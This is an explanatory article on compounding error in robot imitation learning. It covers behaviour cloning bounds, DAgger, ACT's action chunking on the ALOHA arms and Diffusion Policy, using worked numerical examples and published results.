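# Diffusion and action-chunking policies as answers to compounding error in imitation learning

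## How small errors accumulate when a robot copies demonstrations

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recorded examples. In robotics, the examples usually come from a person who steers an arm by remote control while a computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the person's commands many times a second. The person is called the demonstrator, or expert, though a scripted program can fill the same role. A learning algorithm uses the recordings to produce a policy, a rule that takes an observation and returns an action, typically a target position for the joints or the gripper.

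Behaviour cloning is the most direct way to get a policy out of such recordings. It trains a neural network to predict the demonstrator's action from the observation, treating each recorded moment as a separate example. The method needs no reward signal or model of the physics, and the robot does not have to move during training. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) traces the field to Dean Pomerleau's 1989 work on the NavLab, a self-driving vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University, which used a small network to turn coarse camera images into steering angles.

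### From one error to the next

Suppose a robot arm has to lower its gripper over a mug and lift it by the handle, using a policy trained on fifty good recordings. At one step the network's command is two millimetres too far to the left. This error is harmless on its own, but the next camera image shows the mug slightly to the right of where it sat in nearly all the recordings. Training included few such images, so the next command is off by three millimetres. A second later the gripper is two centimetres out of line. No recording contains this view, so the network's output is close to arbitrary. A finger hits the rim and the mug tips over, but the arm continues lifting as if the mug were upright.

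A person would have noticed the drift and corrected it, but the recordings contain few such corrections because a skilled demonstrator seldom drifts.

This growth of small errors during execution is called compounding error. Because of it, a policy's error on the states the demonstrator visited (on-expert error) can differ from its error when it runs by itself (execution error). Ordinary machine learning can treat the two as the same. When a program labels photographs, for example, a wrong label doesn't affect which photograph comes next, but a robot's action changes what its cameras show a moment later.

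A policy can therefore have low error on the states the expert visited and still fail badly. Bagnell describes a policy that steered a car in a video game from screenshots. A simple linear predictor was adequate for the task, and its error on held-out recordings was close to its error on the training data, which rules out overfitting. The car still drove off the road, and training on a very large set of recordings did not fix this.

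### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a number on how bad this can get. Take a task of H control steps, and let each step cost something between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Write J(π) for the expected total cost of the learned policy π, and J(π*) for that of the demonstrator. Let ε be the probability that the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. Then

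J(π) ≤ J(π*) + H²ε.

If the policy and the demonstrator start in the same state, they pass through the same states until the policy makes its first mistake, so the on-expert error applies up to that point. If ε_t is that error at step t, the chance that the first mistake falls on step t is at most ε_t. After that, the policy may be in a state that the training data never covered, where nothing is known about its behaviour. In the worst case, it incurs a loss of 1 at step t and at every later step, for a total of H − t + 1, which is at most H. Summing over all steps gives at most H × (ε_1 + … + ε_H), which equals H²ε because the errors average ε.

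With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, someone used to ordinary supervised learning would expect Hε = 0.1 mistakes per episode, or one every ten episodes. The bound allows an extra cost of H²ε = 10, equivalent to getting ten of the 100 steps completely wrong. Doubling the task to 200 steps doubles the expected mistakes to 0.2 and quadruples the bound to 40. At 1,000 steps the bound reaches 1,000, the highest possible cost, so it no longer rules out any outcome. A robot that takes 50 commands a second reaches 1,000 steps in twenty seconds.

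The bound is a worst case, but real problems of that kind exist. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a predictor guesses each item of a sequence from the one before. In training it gets the correct previous item, but in use it gets its own previous output. For ε = 0.001 and 100 items, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors were independent. Better proofs can therefore improve the constant in front of H²ε, but they cannot remove the square without further assumptions.

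Two of the bound's assumptions matter for robot arms. One is that every action is either correct or a mistake, which suits a choice between "left" and "right". A network that outputs joint angles almost never matches the demonstrator exactly, so if every mismatch counted as a mistake, ε would be close to 1 and the bound would be useless. In continuous control, errors vary in size, and a later section shows that they can grow exponentially with H.

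The other assumption is that a single mistake can spoil all that follows. Ross and colleagues prove a gentler result for the case where it does not. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards, and let ε now be the error on the states that the policy itself reaches. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uHε.

To prove it, they begin with an episode that the policy controls throughout and hand the last step to the demonstrator, then the last two, and so on until the demonstrator controls everything. Each of the H replacements changes the expected cost by at most u times the chance that the policy and the demonstrator would have acted differently at that step. If the demonstrator could recover from any mistake within about five steps, so that u = 5, the numbers above give an extra cost of 0.5. If a mistake breaks the mug, u can be as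 large as H, and the extra cost can again grow with the square of H.

So the damage depends on how forgiving the task is, as well as on the length of the episode. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, point to settings in which behaviour cloning has guarantees that do not worsen with task length.

### Correcting the policy where it goes wrong

The gentler bound requires a low error on the policy's own states, which recordings of the demonstrator do not supply. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm to collect them, called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation). It begins with ordinary behaviour cloning. The policy then runs, and the computer stores the states the policy reaches. The demonstrator labels each state with the correct action, which the computer stores but does not carry out. A new policy learns from these pairs and all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats.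 In early rounds the demonstrator may control some of the steps, because a poor first policy wastes time in states that a better one would never visit.

In theory, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most uHε plus a constant, where ε is now the lowest error that any single policy could achieve on all the states gathered. The proof requires a strongly convex training loss, which deep neural networks do not have, but Bagnell reports that the method still works well in practice.

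Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, with a human demonstrator and a linear controller that steered five times a second. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of data, since the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. DAgger's policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after fifteen. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the demonstrator, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so its recordings never showed Mario right next to one.

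The effect holds for much larger models. *DreamVLA* (2026), which describes a system for training humanoid robots, compares policies trained on equal amounts of data on four simulated tasks. A policy trained on 800 ordinary expert trajectories scored 0, 54, 57 and 0 per cent. One trained on 200 ordinary trajectories and 600 corrective ones, collected over three rounds, scored 54, 60, 69 and 18 per cent. The gains were very uneven, but on two of the tasks policies trained only on ordinary data scored 0 at every quantity tried.

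In a simulator, a program can supply the corrections and a crash does no damage, but on a physical robot every round puts an imperfect policy in charge of a moving machine. *DropoutDAgger* (2017) criticizes the original rule for sharing control because it ignores how dangerous the policy's proposed action is. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Physical AI*, that real attempts also wear out equipment and use energy and supervision, and that a failure can damage an object or leave the robot in a state it cannot continue from.

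Labelling is awkward too. The demonstrator has to give commands to an arm that does not follow them, without feeling the result. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, call such annotation time-consuming and unnatural when the demonstrator works through a second pair of arms. *HG-DAgger* (2018) uses a human-gated variant of DAgger, in which a person watches the policy run, takes over when the robot enters an unsafe region, and keeps full control until the robot is safe again. The labels are better because the person is controlling the robot. The drawback, according to *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026), is that each robot needs a person's constant attention.

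Most of what robot laboratories now call DAgger is closer to this variant than to the original. *RePO-VLA* (2026) uses the label "DAgger-style" for corrections in which the expert provides a whole recovery after a bad state instead of relabeling every state visited. Human corrections are still expensive to scale across tasks and environments, so *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) proposes that coding agents build the corrective experts. Injecting noise while the demonstrator works forces some recoveries into the recordings and avoids repeated rounds of correction, but it can ruin a delicate task. Anyone who has a fixed set of recordings and does not want to run a half-trained robot needs a remedy that works on the recordings alone.

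### Chunks, horizons and context

Behaviour cloning in its simplest form predicts one action from the current observation. Since 2023, most robot policies have instead predicted a sequence of future actions at once, called an action chunk. The prediction horizon k is the number of actions in the chunk. The execution horizon n is the number of those actions the robot carries out before the policy predicts again from new observations. The context length is the number of recent observations the policy takes as input.

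Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, used a context length of 2, a prediction horizon of 16 and an execution horizon of 8 for most of their tasks. The start of an episode then runs like this:

| Policy runs at step | Observations it receives | Actions predicted | Actions executed | Actions discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1–16 | 1–8 | 9–16 |
| 9 | 8 and 9 | 9–24 | 9–16 | 17–24 |
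| 17 | 16 and 17 | 17–32 | 17–24 | 25–32 |

The policy predicts actions 9 to 16 twice, and the newer prediction replaces the older one. The policy never receives observations 2 to 7. If someone nudges the mug at step 2, the robot continues as planned through step 8 and cannot respond until step 9. Chi and colleagues ran their physical robots at ten steps a second, so at that rate the policy makes a new prediction every 0.8 seconds.

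Between predictions the robot acts in open loop, meaning that new observations don't affect the policy's choice of actions. With an execution horizon of 1, the policy acts in closed loop, using a new observation at each step. These terms describe only the policy, since the motors' own controllers measure and correct joint positions throughout. The number of actions predicted and the number executed are separate settings. A policy can predict sixteen actions, execute one and discard the other fifteen, so researchers can test whether a benefit comes from predicting chunks or from executing them.

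The last distinction is between Markovian and non-Markovian demonstrators. A Markovian demonstrator chooses each action from the present state alone, while a non-Markovian demonstrator's choice also depends on the past. Someone who holds the gripper still above the mug for half a second before closing it is non-Markovian, because the images at the start and end of the pause are the same but the right actions differ. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that human demonstrators are always non-Markovian, even when they try not to be, because they draw on earlier observations and on preferences that no sensor records. Scripted programs can be Markovian.

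A policy with a context length of 1 cannot tell the start of the pause from its end. It may stop too briefly or get stuck, even in states the demonstrator visited, before any drift has begun. More corrections would not supply the missing information, but a longer context might. A method that helps a robot copy human recordings may therefore be reducing compounding error, coping with a demonstrator who relies on memory, or both, and we cannot tell which from a higher success rate alone.

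In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues observe that nearly every large robot-policy training effort since 2023 has both predicted and executed chunks of actions. The cases below cover this practice, action chunking, as one remedy for compounding error that needs only recorded data. They also cover diffusion and flow policies, which turn random noise into an action or a chunk over several computed steps.

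## ACT on the ALOHA arms: predicting many actions at once

Two groups introduced the present form of action chunking to robot learning at about the same time in 2023. One group, Zhao and colleagues, wanted cheap arms to do delicate work. Their robot, ALOHA, has two off-the-shelf arms that cost about $5,600 each and are accurate only to within 5 to 8 millimetres. Some of their tasks fail if the robot is off by a few millimetres, so there is little room for drift.

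The operator moves two smaller "leader" arms by hand, and the larger "follower" arms copy their joint angles. Four webcams film the scene, two of them from the followers' wrists. The rig costs less than $20,000. A computer records everything 50 times a second and stores the leaders' joint positions as the actions. The followers' positions would lose information about force, because a follower lags behind its leader when it presses on something, and the size of the gap determines how hard its motors push.

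One person recorded all the demonstrations, each lasting 8 to 14 seconds, or 400 to 700 steps. Most tasks had 50 demonstrations, which is about ten minutes of movement per task and up to an hour of work including resets and mistakes. Threading a velcro tie had 100. The robot tried each physical task 25 times with one trained policy. The simulated results are averages over three training runs with 50 attempts each.

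| Task | Demonstrator | Success of the new method, ACT (%) | Best earlier method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a ziploc bag | Human | 88 | 0 |
| Insert a battery into a remote control | Human | 96 | 0 |
| Open a small lidded cup | Human | 84 | 0 |
| Thread a velcro tie through its loop | Human | 20 | 0 |
| Cut tape and hang it on a box | Human | 64 | 0 |
| Put a shoe on a dummy foot | Human | 92 | 0 |
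| Pass a cube between grippers (simulated) | Script | 86 | 27 |
| Same | Human | 50 | 1 |
| Insert a peg into a socket in mid-air (simulated) | Script | 32 | 3 |
| Same | Human | 20 | 0 |

In the velcro task, errors accumulate over the stages of an episode. The robot lifted the tie in 92 per cent of attempts, grasped its other end in 40 per cent and threaded it in 20 per cent. Zhao and colleagues blame poor visibility, since the tie and the table are both black. They also report that the robot at first failed to unwrap a candy in all ten attempts, though it picked the candy up every time.

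### One observation in, a hundred actions out

ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) takes the four current camera images and the current joint positions as input, so its context length is 1. An image network condenses each image into 300 lists of numbers. A transformer, a network in which every element of a sequence can draw on every other, combines these lists with the joint positions. A second transformer produces a table with k rows and 14 columns, where each row holds the target positions of all twelve joints and both grippers for one step. Zhao and colleagues used k = 100, which covers two seconds. The network computes the whole table in one pass, which takes about a hundredth of a second.

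Training adjusts the network so that its table matches what the demonstrator did over the next 100 steps. Mismatch in continuous actions is usually measured by squared error, which pushes a prediction towards the mean of the recorded actions. ACT uses absolute error (called L1), which pushes it towards the median. If a joint is at 10 degrees in three recordings and at 20 in two, squared error favours 14 degrees, which appears in none of them, and absolute error favours 10. Zhao and colleagues found that absolute error gave more precise actions, although their pseudocode lists the squared version. Using the median does not resolve disagreement between demonstrations, because ACT in effect takes a median for each number in the table separately, and the resulting sequence may be one that no demonstrator performed.

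To deal with such disagreement, Zhao and colleagues trained ACT as a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, an extra network called the encoder compresses the demonstrator's actual chunk into a short list of numbers, z, which the policy receives along with the observation. In principle, z can record that the person handed the tape over a little higher this time, so the policy need not average high and low handovers. A penalty limits how much information the encoder puts into z, because at run time there is no future chunk to encode. The robot then sets z to zero, the centre of its allowed range, so ACT always gives the same output for the same observation.

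### Temporal ensembling

If the robot executes a full chunk before it predicts another, the arm can jerk where the two meet. Zhao and colleagues instead ran the policy at every step, so that successive chunks overlap and several predictions exist for the same moment. Temporal ensembling takes a weighted average of them:

a_t = Σ w_i A_t[i] / Σ w_i, with w_i = exp(−m × i).

Here A_t[i] is the i-th prediction of the action for step t, counting from the oldest (i = 0), and m is a constant. The oldest prediction has the largest weight. According to Hugging Face's *Fix ACT temporal ensembling (#319)*, a change to the company's open-source robot-learning library, LeRobot, the original ACT used m = 0.01.

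Suppose the policy has predicted one joint's target for step 3 three times: 10.0 degrees at step 1, 10.6 at step 2 and 11.2 at step 3. The weights are 1, 0.990 and 0.980, and the command is

(1 × 10.0 + 0.990 × 10.6 + 0.980 × 11.2) / 2.970 ≈ 10.596 degrees.

That is almost the plain average of 10.6 degrees. With m = 0.5, the weights would be 1, 0.61 and 0.37, and the command would be 10.41 degrees, closer to the oldest prediction.

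Once 100 predictions overlap, the newest contributes only about 0.6 per cent of the command, and the weighted average age of the observations behind the command is 58 steps. So although the policy runs 50 times a second, the arm acts mostly on what the cameras recorded more than a second earlier. Another drawback of averaging, Zeng and colleagues point out, is that if two predictions follow different plans, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, their average may follow neither.

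### Fewer decisions

Zhao and colleagues give two reasons why chunks should help. One is that a robot executing k actions per prediction makes H/k decisions instead of H in a task of H steps, which they describe as a k-fold reduction in the task's effective length. Chunking does this without lowering the rate of commands. A lower rate would also reduce the number of decisions, but it slows the demonstrator. In their user study, six people took 62 per cent longer to thread a cable tie or separate two plastic cups at 5 commands a second than at 50.

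The quadratic bound from the previous section shows what this argument needs. Let ε_k be the probability that a chunk contains at least one wrong action, averaged over the demonstrator's states. Any of the H/k chunks may be the first to go wrong, and the damage is at most H, so

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + H × (H/k) × ε_k = J(π*) + H²ε_k/k.

With H = 400 and a single-action error of ε = 0.001, predicting one action at a time gives a worst-case extra cost of 160. With k = 100, the robot makes only four decisions, and the bound falls to 1.6 if the chance of error for a whole chunk is also 0.001. But if each of the 100 actions has an independent 0.001 chance of being wrong, ε_k is about 0.095 and the bound is 152, only slightly below 160. If later actions are harder to predict than earlier ones, the bound can exceed 160.

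Horizon reduction therefore works only if predicting k actions is about as accurate as predicting one, a condition that Lazzati and colleagues also state. This condition is plausible when the errors in a chunk share a cause. If the network misjudges where the cup is, all the actions will be off, and the chunk counts as one mistake. It is much less plausible when the right action depends on something that has not happened yet. In the candy task, the wrapper's seam could end up anywhere after the robot pulled on both ends, so a chunk predicted before the pull could not reliably contain the correct peeling motion.

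For arms that follow absolute position targets, as ALOHA's do, Lazzati and colleagues obtain bounds of the same form, H²ε for single-step policies and H²ε/k for chunked ones. They obtain the same improvement for a policy that makes a new decision at every step from an old observation, so making fewer decisions may not explain the improvement. A later section covers their experiments.

### Pauses

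The other reason is non-Markovian pauses, like the half-second wait over the mug described earlier. At 50 commands a second, that wait produces 25 recorded pairs with the same image. The action is "stay" in the first 24 and "close" in the last. A policy that outputs the median single action will choose "stay" every time it receives this image, so it never closes the gripper.

When the policy predicts a chunk from the same image, the robot doesn't get stuck, as long as the chunk reaches the end of the pause. The recorded chunks begin at different points in the pause, so some contain "close" early and others late. By the thirteenth action, more than half of them have closed the gripper, and the median changes to "close". The robot waits another quarter of a second and then carries on, though its pause is a little too long or too short.

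Zhao and colleagues preferred chunks to a longer context because policies that take past observations as input are prone to causal confusion. The network can learn to rely on a misleading cue, for example by continuing whatever the arm was just doing.

### The ablations

To test the effect of chunk size k, Zhao and colleagues trained a separate policy for each value, turned temporal ensembling off, and averaged the success rate over the two simulated tasks with scripted and human data. The average was 1 per cent at k = 1 and 44 per cent at k = 100. It fell slightly at k = 200 and k = 400, which they attribute to slower reactions and the difficulty of predicting long sequences.

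For the cube task, k = 400 covers the whole episode, so the robot receives one observation and then moves for eight seconds without another. Performance drops surprisingly little, probably because nothing in these simulations moves unless the arms move it, which leaves a robot with a good first prediction little to react to.

The comparison with earlier methods points the same way. All four predicted a single action at a time:

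- BC-ConvMLP is plain behaviour cloning with an image network.
- BeT and RT-1 are transformers that take a series of past observations and choose among discretised actions.
- VINN has no trained policy network and copies the action from the most similar recorded images.

BeT received 100 past observations, covering two seconds, and still failed every physical task, so access to the past was not enough in this test. BeT also used an image network trained separately from the policy, which may have hurt it. It was the only earlier method that Zhao and colleagues tried on four of the six physical tasks. When they modified BC-ConvMLP and VINN to predict chunks, both improved markedly, though ACT stayed well ahead. Much of the gap in the table therefore comes from predicting chunks instead of single actions.

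Temporal ensembling contributed far less. It added 3.3 percentage points to ACT and 4 to BC-ConvMLP, and it made VINN worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that averaging smooths out a network's prediction errors, and that VINN doesn't benefit because it copies actions from the demonstrations.

The variational training appeared to matter greatly on human data, where removing the encoder cut average success on the two simulated tasks from 35.3 per cent to 2 per cent. Removing it made almost no difference on scripted data, as one would expect if the encoder serves to capture human variation.

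That result has not held up. Kang (2026), in *The Latent That Never Was*, re-ran the comparison with the original code and found no setting that came near the published 2 per cent. In ten pairs of training runs on the original images, the policies with the encoder did better by 3.3 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −7.0 to +13.6. Kang also found that z barely helped the policy reconstruct the demonstrator's chunk. This is unsurprising, because the penalty adds 10 to the training loss for each nat of information (about 1.4 bits) in z, while the whole prediction error is about 0.09. In a version of the cube task, policies trained with the encoder, without it and with random noise in its place scored 74.4, 74.2 and 74.0 per cent.

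On these tasks, ACT behaves like a regression policy that predicts chunks of actions, and its success is not evidence that a robot needs a generative model to copy people.

Kang's runs also show how much the training recipe matters. With the original code and human data, training ten times longer raised success on the cube task from 59 to 79 per cent. In the shorter runs, choosing a checkpoint by its validation loss, as the code does, lowered success by 20 points. Differences of a few points, such as the gain from ensembling or the dip beyond k = 100, could easily come from such choices. The rise from 1 to 44 per cent is harder to attribute to them, since two other methods showed the same trend and other laboratories have since found gains from chunks.

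### Several things change with k

The chunk-size ablation shows that chunking helped, but not why. Going from k = 1 to k = 100 cuts the number of decisions by a factor of 100 and lets the policy complete a pause. It also changes the training target. The network has to predict two seconds of movement from each image, which may force it to learn more about the scene, even if the robot used only the first action. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) lists all of these among the current explanations, along with the possibility that acting on older observations is itself useful because the robot's own errors have affected them less.

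The averaged result cannot separate these explanations. An average of 1 per cent over four settings means that the scripted data also scored only a few per cent at k = 1, so human hesitation cannot fully explain the low success rate, although a script that follows a timetable may also wait in place. Temporal ensembling makes the result harder to interpret, because the policy runs at every step and again makes H predictions, yet success rose slightly. Later studies ran two cleaner tests. One held the prediction horizon fixed and varied only the execution horizon, and the other compared demonstrators who pause with ones who don't.

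### Chunking since 2023

ACT's success rates are now out of date. For *ALOHA Unleashed*, Zhao, Tompson and colleagues (2024) collected more than 26,000 demonstrations from 35 operators and trained policies that tied shoelaces and hung shirts on hangers. These policies predicted 50 actions at a time, one second of movement, and executed all of them without temporal ensembling. The researchers also replaced the absolute-error loss with diffusion. On crumpled shirts, the diffusion policy succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts, compared with 25 per cent for a chunked regression policy of similar size. In a simulated task with only 201 demonstrations, regression did better, succeeding in 58 per cent of attempts compared with 48 per cent for diffusion.

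The best chunk length depends on the task. In one simulated insertion task, *ALOHA Unleashed* reports 66 per cent success with chunks of 10 actions, from a single training run, and an average of 58 per cent with chunks of 50. *ACT Tuning Tips*, a document linked from the released ACT code, calls chunk size the most important setting to tune and recommends chunks of about one second of motion. It also suggests dropping temporal ensembling and possibly the encoder.

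Action chunking has become standard. Zeng and colleagues describe execution horizons of half a second to a second in leading systems, and Hugging Face's *ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers)* recommends ACT as the first model for newcomers to LeRobot. Some systems execute only part of each predicted chunk. In *PGDG* (2026), a paper on generating training data for two-armed robots, ACT predicts 30 actions and executes 24. The paper also uses GR00T N1.6, a vision-language-action model (a large robot policy that takes images and a written instruction and outputs actions), which predicts 50 actions and executes 15.

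## Diffusion Policy: producing action sequences from noise

Chi and colleagues, at Columbia University, the Toyota Research Institute and MIT, were the other group to introduce action chunks in 2023. Their Diffusion Policy, like ACT, turns camera images into a sequence of future actions. ACT always gives the same chunk for the same observation, whereas Diffusion Policy starts with random numbers and refines them into a chunk over many steps, so the same observation can lead to different chunks. Pearce, Rashid and colleagues independently applied the idea to a simulated robot task and a 3D video game in *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (2023). Both groups started from the observation that people do not always do the same thing in the same situation.

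### The average of two good actions

Suppose an obstacle stands in front of the gripper. The demonstrator steers around it on the left (action −1) in half of the recordings and on the right (action +1) in the other half. The images just before the turn look the same in both.

A regression policy trained with squared error predicts a single number. If half of the recorded actions are +1 and half are −1, predicting +1 gives an error of 0 for one half and 4 for the other, an average of 2. Predicting 0 gives an error of 1 every time. Zero therefore minimizes the training loss, but it sends the gripper straight into the obstacle. More recordings or a larger network would only bring the prediction closer to 0. Absolute error, which ACT uses, doesn't solve the problem either. With an even split, every prediction between −1 and +1 has an average error of exactly 1, so the loss doesn't favor −1 or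 +1 over 0.

Multimodality means that several distinct actions are good for the same observation. The failure it causes occurs in a state that the demonstrator visited, so it is not itself compounding error. It can lead to compounding error, however, because one step later the gripper is somewhere that no recording covers.

Robot researchers knew about this problem long before 2023, and all three of the earlier methods that Chi and colleagues used for comparison address it in some way:

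- LSTM-GMM, also called BC-RNN, is a recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step). It outputs several bell curves, and the robot draws its action from them.
- BeT, which also appeared in the ACT experiments, sorts recorded actions into clusters and chooses among them.
- IBC (implicit behaviour cloning) learns a score, called an energy, for every possible action, and the robot searches for an action with low energy.

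Chi and colleagues object that LSTM-GMM and BeT need the number of alternatives fixed in advance. IBC does not, but its training is unstable because it estimates a normalising constant by sampling wrong actions. In their tests, IBC's success rate fluctuated so much during training that it was hard to know which version of the network to keep.

### Adding noise and removing it

Diffusion models were already well known as image generators when Chi and colleagues adapted the version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) developed in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. In training, noise is added to good examples, and a network learns to identify the noise. At run time, the network starts from noise alone and removes it a little at a time.

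To make one training example, the computer takes a recorded chunk of actions A and the observation O that preceded it. It picks a noise level s at random between 1 and S, the highest level. It also draws η, a list of random numbers as long as the chunk, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. It then mixes the two:

A_s = √ᾱ_s × A + √(1 − ᾱ_s) × η.

The number ᾱ_s sets how much of the recording survives. It is close to 1 at level 1, where the chunk is almost clean, and close to 0 at level S, where almost nothing but noise is left. The network, written η_θ with θ for its adjustable weights, receives the observation, the noisy chunk and the level. Training adjusts θ to make its estimate of the noise as accurate as possible:

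L(θ) = E ‖η − η_θ(O, A_s, s)‖²,

where E means the average over recordings, noise levels and random draws. Chi and colleagues print this loss without the two scaling factors in the mixture, which come from Ho and colleagues.

At run time there is no recording. The computer draws A_S as pure noise and then applies the following rule for s = S, S − 1, and so on down to 1:

A_{s−1} = (1/√α_s) × [A_s − (1 − α_s)/√(1 − ᾱ_s) × η_θ(O, A_s, s)] + σ_s ξ.

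Here α_s = ᾱ_s/ᾱ_{s−1}, with ᾱ_0 = 1, so α_s describes how much of the signal is removed at noise level s. The bracket subtracts part of the estimated noise, and the factor in front restores the scale. The last term adds a little new noise, where ξ is a random draw and σ_s sets its size. At the final step σ_s is zero, and the output A_0 is the action chunk for the robot.

The obstacle example is small enough to trace by hand. The chunk is a single number, the clean actions are −1 and +1, and there are four noise levels instead of the 100 that Chi and colleagues used. No trained network is needed, because the best possible noise estimate has an exact formula. Given a noisy action x at level s, the average clean action is

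m = tanh(√ᾱ_s × x/(1 − ᾱ_s)),

and the best estimate of the noise is (x − √ᾱ_s × m)/√(1 − ᾱ_s). For σ_s, the trace uses the smaller of the two settings that Ho and colleagues tested. It begins with a random draw of 0.50.

| Level s | Signal scale √ᾱ_s | Noise scale √(1 − ᾱ_s) | Noisy action A_s | Estimated noise | Fresh noise σ_s ξ | Result A_{s−1} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.48 | +0.22 | 0.46 |
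| 3 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.27 | −0.25 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.17 | −0.20 | +0.21 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.53 | −1.54 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the first row, √α_4 is 0.28/0.60 = 0.467 and the factor on the estimated noise is 0.815. The rule gives (0.50 − 0.815 × 0.477)/0.467 ≈ 0.24, and adding the fresh noise raises this to 0.46. After four steps the action is +1, and the gripper passes on the right.

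If only the first piece of fresh noise changes, from +0.22 to −0.74, the action goes from 0.50 to −0.50, −0.70, −0.66 and finally −1.00. The gripper passes on the left, and neither this run nor the previous one ends at 0.

The diffusion loss is also a squared error, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the best noise estimate as the average noise for a given noisy sample. The network therefore still averages, but over a set of recordings that narrows as the noise falls. At level 4, a noisy action of 0.50 is almost as likely to have come from −1 as from +1, and the average clean action is 0.15, near the middle. At level 1, an action of 0.53 could have come from −1 only if the random draw had been more than five standard deviations from zero, so the average covers only the right-hand recordings.

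Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, analysed the same two-point case with infinitely many small steps. Until the signal scale reaches about 0.64, the process pulls samples back towards 0. After that, 0 becomes unstable and each sample moves to one side. Random fluctuations near this point decide which side, while the effects of earlier ones fade. In the trace, the fresh noise that decided between left and right was added in the step that produced the action at level 3, where the signal scale is 0.60.

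The network removes the noise from all the numbers in a chunk together. In the block-pushing task Push-T, described below, a chunk is 16 positions with two coordinates each, or 32 numbers. Since no recording goes left for three steps and then right for three, the network is unlikely to produce such a chunk.

When there is only one right action, a diffusion policy has no alternatives to sample. Chi and colleagues show this for a system whose state changes linearly and whose demonstrator always reacts in proportion to the state. Suppose the gripper is 8 millimetres from its target and the demonstrator halves the distance at each step. The recorded commands are −4, −2 and −1 millimetres. A well-trained diffusion policy converges on these commands, as would a regression policy. To get the second and third commands right, either policy must implicitly learn how the first command moves the gripper.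 If either the physics or the demonstrator's rule is nonlinear, predicting later actions can become much harder.

### Fitting the method to a robot

Running a network 100 times for each prediction is slow. To save time, the part of the network that processes images runs only once per prediction, while the part that removes noise from the actions repeats. On physical robots, Chi and colleagues also used DDIM, a sampling method that allows fewer steps at run time than in training. Their main text reports 10 steps and a delay of 0.1 seconds on an Nvidia 3080 graphics card, but their table of settings lists 16 steps.

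Diffusion Policy compares two networks for removing noise from the action sequence. The convolutional network, which slides small filters along the sequence, worked on most tasks with little tuning but did badly when the right actions changed sharply from one step to the next. The transformer did better with sharp changes but was more sensitive to its settings.

Many newer systems use a close relative of diffusion called flow matching. The computer draws a straight line from a random starting point η to the recorded chunk A, and picks a point on it:

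A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)η,

where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recording). The network v_θ learns the direction and speed of travel along the line, which is A − η everywhere on it:

L(θ) = E ‖v_θ(O, A_τ, τ) − (A − η)‖².

If the recorded action is 1 and the noise is −0.4, the point at τ = 0.25 is −0.05 and the target velocity is 1.4. Many lines connecting noise draws to recorded actions cross at the same point, so the network learns their average velocity there. As in diffusion, this average leads towards the middle at first and towards one side later. At run time the computer starts from noise and takes small steps of size δ, using A_{τ+δ} = A_τ + δ × v_θ(O, A_τ, τ).

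*π0* (2024) describes a vision-language-action model with 3.3 billion parameters that produces chunks of 50 actions in ten flow-matching steps. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) restricts its study to flow policies because industry had adopted them. Diffusion and flow policies are so similar mathematically that *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers* (2026) applies the same techniques for guiding a trained policy to both. Flow policies still must run part of the network several times per chunk, which adds delay. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) proposes starting from the robot's recently executed actions instead of random noise.

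### Why execute eight actions

Chi and colleagues usually chose 2 observations, 16 predicted actions and 8 executed actions as a compromise between sticking to a plan and reacting to what happens.

Executing several actions from each sample keeps the robot from switching between equally good plans. If it chose left or right at random, with equal probability, at every step while the scene remained ambiguous, eight choices in a row would agree only 1 time in 128, and the gripper would move back and forth in front of the obstacle. A chunk needs only one random choice, and after eight steps to the left, the new images usually make left the more likely choice again. Chi and colleagues show this in a Push-T state where the robot can go around the block either way. Diffusion Policy went left in some runs and right in others, but kept to one side within each run. BeT did not keep to one side, while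 LSTM-GMM and IBC were biased towards one.

Executing chunks also helps the robot get through pauses, for the reason given in the discussion of ACT. In the simulated Block Push task, by contrast, a scripted Markovian program supplied the demonstrations, and the best execution horizon was 1, although the convolutional network still predicted 12 actions. This fits the idea that executing chunks helps partly because of the habits of human demonstrators. But Block Push is only one task, and it differs from the others in more than its demonstrator.

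The third consideration is computing delay. By the time the network has finished, the images it used are out of date, but a chunk that reaches 16 steps ahead still contains actions for the present moment. Chi and colleagues simulated delays between the last image and the first action the robot could execute. Success stayed at its peak with delays of up to four steps, which would be 0.4 seconds at the ten commands per second of their physical robots. Later systems compute while the robot moves, as discussed with the costs of long execution horizons.

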